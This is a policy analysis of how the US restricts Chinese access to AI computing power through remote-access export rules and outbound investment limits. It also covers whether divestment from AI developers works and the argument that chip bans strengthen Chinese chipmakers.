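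| Software | Uses a finished program, such as a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently covered |

IAPS argues that the Senate text is too narrow because a Chinese developer that could no longer rent bare machines could still train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS would extend the text to cover platforms, including any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

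The argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would give the executive sweeping power over ordinary software. The Senate text applies to anything on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled goods, software and technology, which covers far more than AI chips. If the definition included finished software, BIS could regulate access to many online programs that have nothing to do with training AI. However, the Senate text covers only access by governments, companies and people connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

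Covering finished software would also let BIS control who may use American AI models. The Secretary of Commerce has already sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both models. IAPS doubts that existing law clearly covers the use of a model over a network, and suggests that Congress could use the act to set out what BIS may and may not do.

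IAPS makes the stronger argument about platforms. Training on a managed platform uses the same chips for the same purpose, so exempting it would mainly push developers to switch to managed-platform contracts. Access to finished models raises different questions, including how far a government should control what foreigners may ask a chatbot, which Congress could settle separately.

### How the November 2026 rule works

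BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the act. Such a rule is binding from publication, though the public can still comment on it and BIS may then revise it. According to the announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

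BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls rented computing power without regulating cloud services by name. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips, depending partly on who will use them remotely. This avoids the Senate's problem of defining a cloud service, but it can apply only when chips are exported or transferred.

Aivres would need a licence to sell Indosat the same 32 racks today because they would be going to Indonesia. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exporters need a licence, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted. The requirement applies regardless of how many chips are shipped or who will use them. BIS decides case by case, considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement,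 according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, products and quantities.

Aivres would also need a licence because of INF Tech. This second requirement applies anywhere outside the United States, including in allied countries. It covers chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the calculation is:

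12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than 4% of the 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are well over the threshold. Even if each had only the TPP of the less powerful H100, they would total about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several "linked data centres", because the rule counts them together. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Common ownership without such a digital link is not enough, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

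The hypothetical cases below apply only this requirement. In each, the data centres are outside the United States, and most of their computing power goes to customers with no connection to China.

| Invented arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 700 H100s | 11.1 million | No |
| One Chinese company rents 800 H100s | 12.6 million | Yes |
| It rents 300 at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million | Yes |
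| It rents 300 at each of three unlinked sites | 4.7 million per site | No |
| Ten Chinese companies each rent 500 at one site | 7.9 million each, 79 million together | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because, as AnJie Broad notes, the text does not specify whether to measure each Chinese customer's access separately or add up the access of all Chinese customers. If BIS measured it separately, one large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies without a licence.

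Unlinked sites hinder training more than they hinder serving users. Chips training one large model exchange results constantly, so 900 chips split across three separate sites are a poor substitute for 900 in one place. But a developer answering users' questions can send each question to whichever site is free. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If many do so, the rule will restrict training more than the sale of AI services.

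### Who counts as a Chinese customer

As with chip sales, the test is whether a customer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Belarus, Cambodia, Iran and North Korea. According to AnJie Broad, a company does not count as Chinese just because it has Chinese founders, staff or minority shareholders.

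The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner rents 5,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. The arrangement counts towards the threshold because the computing power is "for" the Beijing company. Holland & Knight says the same applies if the renter supplies AI models to a Chinese company, even if it did not train them specifically for that company.

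"Commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, are exempt. A Chinese shopping company can rent any number of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show a customer, provided that it uses them only for recommendations and BIS receives a report. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The same chips can do either job, so an operator that never checks how its customers use them has to trust what they say.

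### Why ignorance is no defence

A seller needs this second kind of licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a restricted kind of data centre. Under American export rules, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and a seller that deliberately avoids finding out may be treated as knowing. The November rule also requires the seller to get enough information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese interests directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

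For Aivres, this would mean asking Indosat who was going to use the servers. If Indosat declined to answer, Aivres could not claim ignorance and ship them anyway. It also could not avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

If Indosat had truthfully named an Indonesian bank as its customer, then replaced the bank with INF Tech a year later, the rule would treat this change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they were already installed and never left the rack. Indosat would need a licence before making the switch, and so would any later owner, even one that had no part in the original sale. According to National Law Review, sellers that ship chips without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement.

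Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The only consequence stated in the rule is that those without one may "face future export restrictions." AnJie Broad thinks these restrictions, together with the general law, could mean fines, an end to chip supplies or a place on the trade blacklist. BIS can therefore cause a shortage just by answering applications slowly.

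### Where the controls could fail

American data centres are the clearest gap in the rule. A chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, so renting it to a Chinese developer involves neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. AnJie Broad therefore treats the rule as covering only data centres outside the United States. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Jakarta might rent the same chips from an American company's data centre in the United States, in which case the rule would move the business without reducing the developer's computing power. American authorities can investigate a company in Virginia more easily than one in Indonesia, and can order it to keep records, but this oversight would not cut off the developer's access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to cut off that access.

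Front companies present a different problem. A Chinese developer could set up a firm in another country, put the shares in local people's names and have the firm rent 5,000 H100s. If the firm's papers were convincing, the data centre operator could unknowingly give false information about its customer. The presumption of knowledge would be little help, because it applies when an operator fails to give information, not when it gives false information in good faith.

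The rule guards against front companies by making suppliers consider who controls a customer as well as who holds its shares. Greenberg Traurig explains that these checks should stop companies from using restructurings or spin-offs to escape the rule. AnJie Broad suggests asking who wants the model trained, who decides on the tasks and who will receive the result. A careful front company can lie about all of these, but it cannot easily hide how much computing power it rents. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, 5,000 H100s cost nearly $88 million a year, and a new firm with no known product would have to explain where that money came from.

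A developer could attract less attention by dividing its work among many small tenants. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, replacing 670,000 H100-equivalents without a licence would take about 880 tenants, each renting up to the limit, which is too many fronts for anyone to run discreetly. A developer that needed only a few thousand chips to serve its users might manage with five or six tenants, so the rule is likely to be better at stopping large projects than small ones.

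These checks also affect customers who have nothing to do with China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers, who owns them and how they use the computing power, and that existing contracts may not give suppliers a right to this information. A European hospital or bank that trains a model on confidential records could reasonably object to an American rule that leads its supplier to ask what it is doing, and might prefer a supplier outside US control.

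Suppliers can do much of the checking without looking at customers' data. They can use corporate records to find out who owns a customer, and the customer's bills to measure how much computing power it uses. Banks have long checked who owns their customers in a similar way. The objection that checks are intrusive is stronger when a supplier must find out whom a model is for, or confirm that a recommender system does nothing else, because the customer's assurance may not be enough. Congress or BIS could reduce the intrusion by limiting what suppliers may collect and whom they may show it to, and by letting an independent auditor confirm how a customer uses the chips.

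Customers who dislike the rule have few alternative suppliers while Nvidia dominates the market. But BIS has given them another reason for distrust by insisting that some arrangements have been illegal since 2023, although its published advice had long indicated that they were legal. An operator that relied on that advice now has to decide whether to report itself, and has no assurance that BIS will keep to its current interpretation of the rules.

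## The case for withdrawing investment, and what divestment has achieved

AI developers need money to buy or rent chips, and a church, university or pension fund can refuse on its own to supply it, without waiting for a government to write a rule. Investors can also put pressure on companies in their own country, which export controls on foreign buyers do not do. This makes divestment attractive to people who want AI companies everywhere to behave more carefully.

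No large investor appears to have excluded AI developers as a group in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on divestment comes mostly from campaigns against fossil fuels and against apartheid in South Africa. Supporters of those campaigns expected share sales to lower a company's share price and make it more expensive to raise money. They also expected the publicity to stigmatize the company, which could then lose customers, staff, political support and other investors.

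### How a sale of shares could raise a company's costs

Selling existing shares takes no cash from the company, so divestment can put financial pressure on it only by lowering the share price. Suppose a share sells for $100 and investors expect it to pay $10 a year indefinitely, a return of 10%. If the price falls to $95, the same $10 is a return of about 10.5%. The company must now offer new investors that return too, which raises its cost of capital, and a project that would return 10.2% is no longer worth funding.

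Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how far the price would have to fall. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the final version in 2025. In their model, some investors refuse to hold a targeted group of companies, while the rest weigh expected return against risk. The refusal widens the gap between the targeted companies' cost of capital and other companies' by approximately:

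market risk premium × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset, which Berk and van Binsbergen put at 6% a year. The formula then needs three inputs:

- *V* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market.
- *γ* is the share of investors' wealth whose owners refuse to hold them.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of the rest of the market. It is 1 if they move in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

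The remaining investors own only 1 − *γ* of the wealth but must hold all the targeted shares, so those shares make up *V*/(1 − *γ*) of their portfolios instead of *V*, an increase of *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The extra shares add risk only to the extent that they move independently of everything else these investors own, which 1 − *ρ*² measures. If *ρ* were 1, the targeted shares would be perfect substitutes for others, and their price would not have to fall.

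To estimate the effect in the real market, Berk and van Binsbergen counted a company as targeted if it was in a broad index of American shares but not in FTSE4Good, an index of companies that pass ethical tests. Targeted companies made up 27% of the market by value, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the others. About 2% of mutual-fund money was in funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. From these figures, they calculated that divestment widens the gap in the cost of capital between the two groups by 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that paid 10% for its capital would pay at most about 10.0044%.

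Other inputs raise the estimate only slightly. Industry groups put the share of socially minded investors as high as 33%, which would raise the estimate to 10.6 basis points. *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) reports that 84% of investors would have to hold only clean stocks for the gap in the model to reach one percentage point.

Berk and van Binsbergen also studied price changes when companies entered or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined the index, which was not statistically different from zero. Even if the rise was real, it would lower the cost of capital by only about one basis point, assuming the effect is spread over 20 years. The test does not support a large effect, but it cannot rule out a small one. Powell reports that Berk and van Binsbergen themselves warn that such a test has close to a 50% chance of getting even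 the direction of the effect wrong.

### The formula applied to listed AI companies

The large listed companies that build AI models or supply the chips make up a much larger share of the stock market than most targets of past divestment campaigns did. The table's inputs are all illustrative, including a market risk premium of 6% and a correlation of 0.85 with the rest of the market.

| Share of investors' wealth that refuses AI shares | Widening of the gap if AI companies are 5% of the market | If they are 30% of the market |
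|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 basis points | 1.0 basis point |
| 10% | 0.9 basis points | 5.6 basis points |
| 33% | 4.1 basis points | 24.6 basis points |

In the formula, the effect grows in proportion to the targeted companies' share of the market. Other investors can easily buy up the unwanted shares of a small industry, but buying more of an industry that is already 30% of the market leaves them badly diversified, so they want a larger discount.

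The effect is still modest. A company that raised $100 billion at a 10% cost of capital would pay $10 billion a year. Even if it bore the whole of the wider gap, it would pay about $10 million more a year if 2% of investors refused its shares, and about $250 million more if a third did.

The size of these companies also makes it harder to recruit investors to the boycott. A fund that excludes 30% of the market gives up much of its diversification, and its members will notice if AI shares do well. The correlation may also be higher than 0.85, since many other companies' profits now depend on AI spending. At a correlation of 0.95, the estimate for a 2% boycott falls from 1.0 to 0.4 basis points.

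### Studies that find a larger effect

A 2009 study by Hong and Kacperczyk found much larger differences for "sin stocks", such as shares in tobacco and gambling companies. These sold for 15 to 20% less than they should have and returned 3.5% a year more than comparable shares, according to Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues in *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*. That difference in returns is nearly 800 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. But tobacco companies also faced lawsuits, and investors would want a higher return for that risk even if nobody boycotted the shares. Later work that Gehricke and colleagues cite found no significant difference in the cost of new equity between sin companies and others, although sin companies paid more for new debt.

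In their own study, an unreviewed draft, Gehricke and colleagues tracked actual sales using the quarterly holdings of 176 ESG exchange-traded funds from 2013 to 2022. Most of these funds copy an index. They counted a divestment whenever a fund cut its holding in a company to zero and did not buy back in, which gave 45,397 divestments. They then tested whether each company's returns over the next five quarters were related to the number of funds that had divested from it, adjusting for market movements and the company's size and profitability.

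When one fund left, the share price fell at first but had recovered by the end of the five quarters. When five left in the same quarter, the company's cumulative returns were almost 16% lower over the period. Each additional departure was associated with a 0.067% rise in the cost of capital a quarter later. That rise reversed after three or four quarters, and a larger one followed in the fifth. If the 0.067% is in percentage points, it equals 6.7 basis points, about 15 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for the whole ESG movement.

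The sales probably did not cause most of this. Gehricke and colleagues do not know why the funds sold. An index may drop a company after a scandal or because the company has shrunk, and five funds are most likely to sell together when something has gone badly wrong. Their definition of divestment also excludes sales where the fund later bought back in. Funds are more likely to buy back into a company that recovers, so the sample may contain too many companies that kept doing badly. The study shows that companies dropped by several ESG funds at once tend to do poorly, but it is weak evidence that a boycott would hurt a company's performance.

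### What stigma can do

A pledge to divest may matter even if the sale itself does not. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo argue in *Voice Through Divestment* (2023) that well-known institutions can influence much larger investors by announcing that they will sell. Some of those investors may come to share the moral objection, while others may conclude that new laws are coming and that the shares have become riskier.

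Their main example is Ireland, whose parliament ordered the national investment fund in July 2018 to sell its fossil-fuel holdings. The fund had only €72 million in 38 such companies, and its stake in Exxon Mobil was 21,350 shares out of more than 4 billion. Yet over the seven days around the decision, the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves lost 4.1% of their value, about $21 billion, beyond what movements in the world stock market would explain. The Irish fund owned shares in only 16 of them, and its holdings were too small for its sales to have caused such a fall.

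Becht and colleagues then tested whether this happened more widely. They used Twitter data to find the 25 days on which divestment pledges spread furthest, and measured share prices over three-day periods. The American companies that the campaign had named lost 0.9% on average, or $87 billion in total. Other heavy emitters, such as cement makers and airlines, lost 0.2%, even though the campaign was not asking anyone to sell their shares. Companies with the best climate ratings showed no significant change.

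The losses among cement makers and airlines are the strongest part of the evidence, because fear of regulation explains them better than a wave of selling does. But pledges may spread furthest on Twitter when climate policy is already in the news, and that news could lower the same share prices. The calculation in the Irish case adjusted for movements in the world stock market but not for the price of oil, which can change a lot in a week. A three-day fall in a company's share price also does not show that the company will pay more for capital a year later.

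Even so, stigma looks more promising than price pressure, because it can work through lawmakers. In 2021 Ireland passed a climate law that committed it to stop issuing new licences for oil and gas exploration. Becht and colleagues believe Ireland's decision to divest added impetus, though the same voters and politicians may have wanted both. Shell took the divestment campaign seriously enough to warn in a 2017 report that more divestment could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price and its ability to raise capital.

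The campaign against apartheid had the same aim and far more time. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that neither the pressure on shareholders to sell nor companies' decisions to leave South Africa had much discernible effect on the companies' value or on South African financial markets. They attribute this partly to how little of the companies' business was in South Africa. NextBillion quotes another of their explanations, that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries."

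The study measures financial markets, so it cannot show whether the campaign helped to end apartheid by changing opinion. Gehricke and colleagues cite an account in which stigma deterred people from working for the companies involved. AI developers might be unusually vulnerable to that, since they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom could easily find work elsewhere. They may be less vulnerable to losing customers, who can use a chatbot without anyone knowing. No campaign against AI developers has yet been large enough to test either guess.

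A divestment campaign would also need a clear target. The fossil-fuel movement could publish a list of 200 companies ranked by their reserves and ask investors to sell their shares in all of them. A similar list would be harder to draw up for AI, because many companies that build AI models also run search engines, shops or office software, and critics disagree about which AI work is dangerous. Judging by Ireland, an institution's reputation may matter more than the size of the holding it gives up, although signals generally carry more weight when the sender has to sacrifice more.

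### When expensive capital makes conduct worse

Divestment could make a company's conduct worse even if it succeeds in raising the company's costs. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) studied how companies' emissions changed with their financing costs. Heavy polluters emitted more when capital became more expensive for them, while cheaper capital changed clean companies' emissions very little because they had few left to cut.

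This is because a higher cost of capital makes distant rewards worth less today. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on cleaner equipment that will save it $200 million in ten years. At a cost of capital of 6%, that saving is worth about $112 million today, so the investment pays. At 8%, it is worth about $93 million, and the company is better off keeping its old equipment.

Powell reports that in Hartzmark and Shue's data on companies listed in the United States from 2002 to 2020, a rise of one percentage point in a heavy polluter's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per $1 million of sales. In an illustrative calculation with one dirty and one clean company in different industries, each with sales of $35 billion, a gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital raised total emissions by 83,720 tonnes.

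That is less than 0.2% of what the dirty company in the example emits. It also assumes a gap more than 200 times as wide as the one Berk and van Binsbergen think divestment has produced. If they are right, divestment has been too weak to do much good, or to do much harm through this route. The finding matters more for a campaign large enough to affect financing.

Hartzmark and Shue got a different result when they calculated the effect of investors moving money from a dirty company to a cleaner one in the same industry. In that calculation, emissions fell by 18,326 tonnes because customers could switch to the cleaner competitor. Customers will buy cement from whichever company sells it cheaply, but they have little reason to buy software instead of cement.

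Their research is about pollution, and applying it to AI takes some guesswork. A developer short of money might release a model sooner to bring in revenue, and postpone safety work whose benefits are years away. Customers can also switch between AI models fairly easily, which suggests that investors would do better to favour the more careful developers than to avoid the whole industry. To do that, investors need to be able to tell which developers are more careful, and they have no measure of safety as simple as tonnes of carbon.

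Selling a polluting or controversial business can also improve a company's reputation without changing how that business operates. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 1,105 American industrial plants sold between 2000 and 2020. The sellers' environmental ratings went up, but pollution at the plants did not fall. The buyers were often companies that faced less scrutiny. A technology company that sold its stake in a controversial AI developer might similarly improve its own image while the developer carried on as before.

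### Buying shares and using the votes

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should hold its shares and use their rights of control. The best-known success of this approach is Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that got climate-minded directors elected to Exxon Mobil's board. It held only about $40 million of Exxon Mobil shares, so it had to persuade much larger shareholders to vote for them.

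Gehricke and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales in which voting produces the best outcome if most investors are socially responsible. If most are not, voting fails and only selling shares can push a company to improve. Critics of AI developers are probably a minority of shareholders at present, so they would lose most votes, but they would also be too few to move the share price much by selling. At Meta, the other shareholders could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg even if they all voted together, because his special shares give him a majority of the votes.

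### Why refusing new money is different

Several leading AI developers are private companies that fund their growth by selling new shares to a few large backers. Berk and van Binsbergen's model fits them poorly because it describes a market in which thousands of investors can buy shares that others no longer want. When a backer declines to buy new shares, the developer does not receive the cash unless someone else provides it. Alpha Architect (2025), a research firm that summarised Berk and van Binsbergen's paper, also distinguishes between trading existing shares and investing new money.

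Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $300 billion wants to raise $30 billion, which would normally give the new investors about 9% of the enlarged company. Then a backer who had planned to put in $12 billion refuses. The other investors might make up the difference but bargain the developer's valuation down to $200 billion, so that it has to give up about 13% of the company to raise the same $30 billion. If nobody makes up the difference, the developer is short $12 billion, enough to rent about 685,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each.

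In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If any one of them had pulled out, OpenAI would have had to replace more than a quarter of the money. That would have been hard, because very few investors can provide $30 billion. A large investor could also attach conditions to its money, such as independent testing before each release, which it could not do after selling its shares.

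The backers with this power have strong reasons not to use it. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so some of the money they invest in a developer comes back as revenue, and they have more to lose than an ordinary investor if the developer slows down. They could also refuse to supply the developer, which is a separate source of leverage from investment. A university that owns a few shares in Amazon has no such power over OpenAI beyond its say as one of Amazon's shareholders.

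This leverage may not last. A developer with fast-growing revenue can pay for more of its computing power itself, and one that lists on a stock exchange can raise money from many more investors. Any one investor's refusal would then be closer to the case Berk and van Binsbergen describe.

### When a state forbids the investment

A government can deal with the problem of replacement buyers by restricting all its investors at once, as the United States has done for some investments in China. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule prohibits Americans from making some investments in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and requires them to notify the Treasury of others.

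For AI, the rule depends partly on how much computation is used to train a system. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. They must report an investment if the system used more than 10²³ operations. Systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes face restrictions below those thresholds. About 3,250 H100 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, assuming each runs at 40% of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

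The rule exempts publicly traded shares. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, this does little to weaken it, because buying a listed share from another investor puts no money into the company. The rule mainly covers new shares in private companies, joint ventures and similar deals, where an American investor may also bring management advice, contacts and prestige. The US government cited those benefits as one of its reasons for the rule.

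Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered and extends the restrictions to several other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It gives the Treasury 450 days, or until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

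Like the chip controls, these rules are meant to constrain China, but they are likely to constrain it less. Chinese developers can raise money from their own technology companies, state funds and investors in other countries, and that money buys as much as American money does. A developer that cannot get Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives.

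## The case that supply restrictions weaken those who impose them

Sceptics of the chip controls agree that Chinese developers have few good alternatives to Nvidia today, but argue that a ban creates them by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Sales to these customers pay for better chips, while the American supplier loses revenue and its former customers learn to do without it. If they are right, a restriction loses some of its power each time a government uses it.

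### Who makes the argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that American policy had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese AI developers to design for domestic hardware. His main fear is that freely downloadable Chinese models will come to run best on Huawei's chips, and that as those models spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, buyers there will choose Huawei too. He said he could accept losing the Chinese market but saw no reason to concede it.

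Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that it wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the United States began to require licences for the AI chips it was selling to China. Huang has also become more cautious since November 2026, when he briefly lost his job in a scandal over a Megaspeed executive. On 1 December he still warned House committees that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, though he accepted that the government should not permit every sale. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate two days later, does not mention Huawei. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia had meanwhile come to support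 writing the overseas data-centre rule into law. Huang has reasons to soften his tone while his company is under investigation, so this is poor evidence that he has changed his mind.

The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that favours open digital markets, makes a similar case, though unlike Nvidia, it does not sell chips. It argues that "weaponization inevitably diminishes market domination", because a country that has been cut off will try to depend less on whoever cut it off. It concedes that Huang's view suits Nvidia, but points out that the memory maker Micron has its own interest in lobbying for tighter controls on chipmaking tools.

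The group also draws on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding told Wang (2025), in the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, and did not necessarily monopolise the most advanced inventions. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he gives the example of electricity, which almost every industry could use. On this view, a few months' lead in the best models matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices use good ones.

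Ding's theory is about economic power over decades and only partly supports the sceptics. Serving users takes computing power too, so a chip shortage could slow adoption as well as invention. According to Lawfare, Ding also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. If so, China may pose less of a threat than supporters of the controls suppose, but that has no bearing on whether the controls strengthen its chipmakers.

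### A guaranteed market helps only a firm that can supply it

A ban on foreign chips increases demand for local ones, but it increases local sales only if the local firm could make more chips than customers were buying. A firm whose output was already limited by a shortage of tools or memory will have a longer waiting list and sell no more than before.

In the invented example below, a chipmaker has made 500,000 chips so far, and its unit cost falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. Its customers want 150,000 of its chips this year if they can also buy foreign ones, and a million if they cannot.

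| Invented case | Sold this year | Total made to date | Unit cost, compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 150,000 | 650,000 | 100% |
| Ban, but memory for only 250,000 chips | 250,000 | 750,000 | 95% |
| Ban, with no shortage of memory or tools | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 76% |

The ban multiplies demand by nearly seven in each of the last two rows, but the chipmaker's costs fall by 5% in one and 24% in the other. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on which Chinese firms had spare capacity.

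Export controls seem to have helped Chinese toolmakers win customers at home. Before the controls, they held only 10 to 15% of their home market, despite state support since 2014, because chip factories preferred foreign machines. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that their share then rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40% in tools for etching and for depositing thin films. This is the sceptics' best evidence that restrictions weaken those who impose them. Beijing had urged factories for years to buy Chinese tools, and the fear of losing foreign supply apparently persuaded them to do so.

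CSIS thinks that most of the gains were probably in tools for older generations of chips. The United States still lets Chinese factories buy many foreign tools of that kind. So foreign toolmakers seem to have lost sales of tools that nobody had banned, because the controls made customers fear a later ban. Those lost sales did not serve the purpose of the controls, which were never meant to withhold older-generation tools.

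The case is weaker for AI chips. According to an estimate McGuire cites, Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory in 2025 to finish most of the dies it could make, so more customers would not have helped. Geopolitical Monitor also identifies this memory as the binding limit on China's best AI chips. Huang disagrees. He told Patel that China has plenty of processors and HBM2, an old generation of the memory, and can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Patel replied that the newest memory may carry data almost ten times as fast as HBM2. Linking chips increases total memory bandwidth, but each extra chip needs its own memory, so a memory shortage limits that solution too.

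### What the sales pay for

Huang's account assumes that revenue from a protected market lets Huawei improve faster, but money was probably not the main thing Chinese chip firms lacked. CSIS estimates public funding for the industry since 2014 at $150 billion, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act authorised in 2022, and Beijing could presumably have spent more.

Customers give manufacturers feedback from using their products, which subsidies can't provide. A factory that runs a Chinese etching machine every day finds its faults and tells the maker. A developer that trains models on Huawei's chips finds errors in Huawei's software, which Geopolitical Monitor describes as a long-standing weakness. DeepSeek has published what other developers need to run its models on Huawei hardware, which saves each of them work. CSIS likewise thinks the most important effect of the controls was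 to align what Chinese customers buy with what Chinese suppliers plan to make.

Such learning happens only if the local product is good enough to use and the supplier can get the means to improve it. American controls on tools and memory make improvement harder but not impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too lenient let evasion continue.

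### What the imposing country loses

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% between the start of Joe Biden's presidency and May 2025, according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since put the share at zero and says the policy "has already largely backfired". The lost sales would weaken American chipmaking only if they reduced Nvidia's research spending or deprived the company of an advantage it cannot get elsewhere.

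So far Nvidia shows little sign of being short of money. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, the month it stopped selling H200s in China, according to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. As long as other customers will buy every chip it can produce, they will take most of the chips that China would have bought. A fall in demand elsewhere would change this quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to their innovation from the controls, though the study may have come too soon to detect a slow decline.

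The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the stock-market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, or about $1 billion each, and that of the Chinese targets by only $18 billion. The American companies' revenue also fell by 8.9% on average. The revenue figure is more useful, because the comparison of stock-market losses leaves out Huawei, the most important target, which has no listed shares.

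Toolmakers have more to lose than Nvidia, since China is a large part of their business. The Internet Governance Project reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level of a decade earlier, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. By a rough calculation, imports from the United States still about doubled, from around $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion, but they would have reached nearly $12 billion if the share had held. American companies may have made some of the missing sales from Singapore, where they build tools and which also gained share.

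### Whether selling chips creates dependence

More fundamentally, Huang claims that sales keep Chinese developers tied to Nvidia. They write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and rewriting them for another chip takes time and money. He compares CUDA to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which have kept their users for decades. Washington has leverage over customers who depend on CUDA but loses it once they move to Huawei.

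Patel answered that China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built rival cars and phones that now dominate its market. Developers in the United States already run their models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. He also noticed a tension in Huang's position. If Huawei's chips can fully replace Nvidia's, selling Nvidia's chips to China would not make China very dependent on them. If they can't, a ban deprives China of something valuable. Huang replied that people take what they can get when they have no better choice. That explains why Chinese customers buy from Huawei, but it also implies that the ban leaves them with a worse chip.

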